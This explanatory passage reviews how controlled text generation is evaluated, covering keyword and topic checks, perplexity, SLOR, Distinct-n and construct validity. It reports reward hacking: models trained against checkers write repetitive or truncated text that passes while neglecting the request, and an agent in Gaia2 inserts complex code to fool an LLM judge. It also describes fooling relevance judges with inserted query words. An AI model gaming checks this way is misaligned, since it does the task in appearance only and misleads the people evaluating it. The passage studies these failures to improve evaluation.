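"Telescope, ring, night." contains all three keywords from the request for a sentence about a telescope, so it passes a perfect keyword check even though it isn't a sentence. Topic checks that count words have the same weakness. PPLM and FUDGE use a list of words, such as "planet" and "orbit" for space, to steer GPT-2 towards a topic. If the evaluation counted words from that list, a system could get a high score by printing the list.

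In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) counted words from a second list that the system had not received. They built this list by taking the nearest neighbour of each original word in GloVe, a collection of word vectors in which words used in similar contexts lie close together. They skipped any neighbour that contained a word from the original list or was contained in one, which excluded most plurals. The score was the average number of different words from the new list in each text. A system can raise this score only by using related words it was not given.

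FUDGE's topic test largely followed PPLM's, with 420 texts per system. People also compared FUDGE's texts with those of each of the other systems, marked which were on topic, and rated fluency from 1 to 5. FUDGE's human scores are ranges because people rated its texts in four comparisons.

| System | Held-out words per text | On topic, according to people (%) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 0.22 | 16 | 4.11 |
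| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 0.28 | 24 | 3.95 |
| Weighted decoding | 0.14 | 49 | 2.50 |
| PPLM | 0.48 | 45 | 4.05 |
| FUDGE | 0.59 | 74–78 | 4.16–4.30 |

Weighted decoding makes every word on the original list more likely, and it often repeated those words over and over. It scored below unsteered GPT-2 on the held-out list, but people marked 49% of its texts as on topic, slightly more than for PPLM. They may have been right, since a text that keeps repeating "planet" and "orbit" is about space in some sense. Its low fluency rating reflects the repetition.

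The held-out count works better for ranking systems than as a success rate. FUDGE's texts averaged 0.59 held-out words each, so at least 41% contained none, yet people judged only about a quarter of all its texts off topic. One of its texts about space describes a mysterious ship landing on Earth, but "ship" is on neither list.

Inserted words can also mislead language models used as judges. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) tests judges of search results on passages made of random words. When the search query was inserted into these passages, GPT-4 with a basic prompt labelled about 26% of them perfectly relevant. A judge of topic constraints does a similar job, so it would be useful to test it on a few nonsense texts that contain the topic's name.

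### Fluency and variety

Because a text can meet a constraint and still be unreadable, papers usually report a fluency score beside the success rate. The most common is perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−ln p(S) ÷ |S|)

Here p(S) is the probability the model gives to the text S, and |S| is its length in tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

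Perplexity penalises rare words even where they fit. SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, adjusts for this by comparing the text's probability with the probability of its words taken separately:

SLOR = (ln p(S) − ln u(S)) ÷ |S|

where u(S) is the product of each token's probability without any context. Suppose a word makes up 1 in 100,000 words of ordinary text, but the model gives it a probability of 1 in 100 after "the rings of". Perplexity treats it as an unlikely word, whereas SLOR gives it credit for being 1,000 times as likely in this context. Higher values are better.

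The choice between perplexity and SLOR can change how models compare. In the sentiment tests by Lorandi and Belz, zero-shot Falcon had an average perplexity of 1,911 and PPLM had 30, but their SLOR scores were almost equal, at 12.7 and 12.9.

Neither score would show that a system writes much the same text every time. Distinct-n measures variety by dividing the number of different n-word sequences by the total number of n-word sequences. "The red dog and the red cat" has seven words, five of them different, so its Distinct-1 is 5/7. It has six two-word sequences, and "the red" occurs twice, so its Distinct-2 is 5/6.

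Distinct-n falls as a sample grows, because common words keep recurring. PPLM's Distinct-1 was 35% in Yang and Klein's test of 60 texts per topic and 6% in Lorandi and Belz's much larger test. Distinct-n scores are therefore comparable only within a study. The next table gives Lorandi and Belz's results for topic control, with Distinct-n in per cent.

| System | SLOR | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Distinct-3 |
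|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 15.0 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| LLaMa2 70B, zero-shot | 13.4 | 5.2 | 31.5 | 59.4 |
| PPLM | 13.1 | 6.0 | 36.2 | 66.9 |
| GeDi | 11.5 | 8.7 | 61.9 | 89.1 |
| Prior CTG | 11.1 | 9.6 | 47.9 | 76.5 |

CTRL has the best SLOR of all the systems and by far the least variety. More than nine in ten of its three-word sequences also occur elsewhere in its output. Lorandi and Belz attribute the repetition to its strong reliance on control codes, the labels placed in front of its texts. The repetition probably raises its SLOR, since stock phrases are easy for another language model to predict.

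Only 40.6% of CTRL's texts were on topic, so its low variety did not help it meet the constraint. But a similar system that happened to repeat phrases suited to the topic would get excellent scores for both success and fluency.

### Training towards the checker

Khalifa and colleagues produced systems of this kind by using the check itself as a training reward. They trained GPT-2 on 17 separate constraints. Nine required a single word, four required at least one word from a topic list, and four required a classifier to assign a label such as "very positive" or "clickbait".

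The simplest method rewarded the model only for passing the classifier. It reached a high pass rate early in training, with texts such as "Featuring the highest quality performance performance performance", which the classifier accepted as very positive. A second method also took into account how likely each text was under the original GPT-2. This kept the sentences fluent, but the model ended up writing the same one every time. Each of 10,000 sampled texts was a message thanking the reader for supporting the journalism that "our community needs".

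A third method subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model, but two sentences still made up about 80% of its sample for the same constraint.

Repetition within a text and repetition across texts need different measures. Khalifa and colleagues calculated Distinct-n within each text, which detects "performance performance performance" but not the same fluent sentence generated 10,000 times. To detect repetition across texts, they used Self-BLEU, which measures how much the texts in a sample overlap with each other.

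Their own method aimed for a definite target, which Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, also use:

g(y) ∝ a(y) · b(y)

Here a(y) is the original model's probability of writing text y, and b(y) is 1 if the text passes and 0 if it fails. Suppose a model can write only four texts, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and only the last two pass. The target model writes those two with probabilities of 67% and 33%. A model that always writes the third text also passes every time, but it has lost the variety of the original. Khalifa and colleagues' method kept much more variety than the other three methods, but its average pass rate was still below 100% when training stopped.

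Kim and colleagues point out that a system can match the target exactly by generating texts until one passes. This guarantees a success rate of 100%, even if the model never receives the instruction. The number of attempts needed depends on how often the model passes without the instruction. Ordinary GPT-2 would need about 17,000 attempts, on average, to produce a text containing "amusing". Papers should therefore report the number of attempts allowed per request alongside the success rate.

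### Passing the check and neglecting the request

The same problem occurs in current models. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studied IFBench, a benchmark that adds a constraint to an ordinary request and uses a program to check whether the response meets it. Three language models rated how well each response answered the request, on a scale from 1 to 10.

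DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote an explanation that was rated 9.33. When the request also required exactly five numbers, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". This received full credit for meeting the constraint but was rated 2.00. Among the frontier models tested, those that met more constraints tended to give poorer answers, although the models answered well without the constraints.

Some of this loss may be unavoidable, since an awkward constraint can make a good answer harder to write. Yoon and colleagues trained five small models or model settings using the check as a reward. Average constraint satisfaction rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while average quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. The table shows the results of several rewards for one of the models, Qwen3-1.7B.

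| Reward | Constraints met (%) | Quality | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraint check | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Check and likelihood | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| Check and likelihood, with limits | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |

When the check was the only reward, the answers became much shorter. Yoon and colleagues then added a bonus for likelihood, the probability that the original model assigns to the answer given the request alone. Likelihood is closely related to perplexity. Rewarding it led to long, repetitive texts in which only 18% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 71% before training. A measure of fluency can therefore stop being useful once a model is trained to maximise it.

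The last row shows CALIF, the paper's proposed solution. Before training, the model answers each request once with the constraint and once without it. The likelihoods of these two answers become the lower and upper limits. During training, an answer that passes gets a fixed bonus if its likelihood lies between the limits, and no reward if it lies above the upper one. This preserved quality, but constraint satisfaction rose by only 6.6 points instead of 19.2. Much of the larger gain may have depended on making the answers worse.

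Language models gave the quality ratings, and their ratings may be biased. But a simple bias toward longer answers can't explain the results, because the longest answers had the lowest rating.

A model trained against a flawed judge can also raise its score by exploiting the judge's errors. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, researchers used a language model's verdicts as part of the reward. The agent learned to insert increasingly complex code into its outputs, which led the judge to pass wrong ones. Adding a style check stopped this. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains more generally that if training makes wrongly accepted answers more common, the average reward can rise while the share of correct answers falls. Using one classifier to both steer and score a text creates a less active form of the same circularity.

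*IFDECORATOR* (2025) proposes a separate check of whether the response does what the user wanted. A response earns the reward only if it passes both this check and the checks on individual constraints.

### What the constraint leaves out

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Even if no one has trained a model on the check, a model that passes for "positive" or "about astronomy" has shown only that it did part of what a user usually means by such a request.

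One omission is degree. A user who asks for a slightly more cheerful email may get one full of exclamation marks, and a positive-or-negative check will pass it. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measure this for rewriting tasks by placing each text on several scales from 0 to 1. They compare the change the user requested with the change the model made:

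miscalibration = error along the requested direction ÷ size of the requested change

side effects = size of the unrequested change ÷ size of the whole change

Suppose a user wants an email to be 0.2 more positive and otherwise the same. The model makes it 0.4 more positive and 0.3 shorter. The whole change is √(0.4² + 0.3²), or 0.5. Miscalibration is 0.2 ÷ 0.2, or 1, because the model overshot by as much as the user asked for. The side-effect score is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6.

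Chang and colleagues applied this to reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest side effects of the Llama models, but its median side-effect score was 0.72, where 1 would mean that all of the change was unrequested. Larger models were better at making changes of the right size, but side effects remained high. Chang and colleagues did not test sentiment, where side effects could include a change in the facts.

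Sentiment is also directed at something in particular. "The old phone was a disaster, and this one fixes everything" is a positive review of the new phone, although half of it is negative. FinancialPhraseBank, one of the datasets that Farajidizaji and Raina used, labels sentences by their sentiment towards a particular company or event. A general sentiment check doesn't identify what the sentiment is about, so it could pass a text that praises the wrong product.

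Topic checks also don't measure how thoroughly a text covers its topic. A paragraph that explains why Saturn has rings passes, and so does one that only repeats that space is big. It can also be unclear whether a brief mention should count. "My brother studies astronomy and never washes up" mentions astronomy but is about the brother, and a classifier's list of classes doesn't include a rule for such cases.

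Then there is the rest of the request, which the answer "No. 0 1 2 3 4," left out entirely. *Does Steering Break Your Model* (2026) uses a combined score from an earlier benchmark, AxBench, for the three qualities that SteerEval grades separately: concept, relevance and fluency. The score is their harmonic mean:

combined score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

If a text scores 0.9 for sentiment, 0.1 for relevance and 0.9 for fluency, the ordinary average is 0.63 but the harmonic mean is 0.25, so high sentiment and fluency scores can't make up for an irrelevant answer. The separate scores are still worth publishing, because the combined score doesn't show which part failed.

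### The case for simple rates

Most of these broader measures need a language model or a person to judge relevance and quality, which brings back the errors that the success rate was supposed to avoid. Chang and colleagues chose properties that fixed rules can measure, so that evaluator errors would not be mistaken for model failures. Yoon and colleagues also say that program-based checks make evaluation cheap and reproducible, but they criticize using the resulting score on its own. They note that Artificial Analysis, a widely used evaluation platform, measures instruction following only by the share of IFBench constraints that models meet.

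A simple pass rate is better evidence of failure than of success. A text that fails a perfect check has not met the constraint, however fluent or varied it is, so if 30% of texts fail, at most 70% can be fully satisfactory. A low pass rate is therefore enough to show that a model has a problem. The check also identifies the failed texts for someone to read, and a developer can rerun it on every new version to see whether the same requests still fail.
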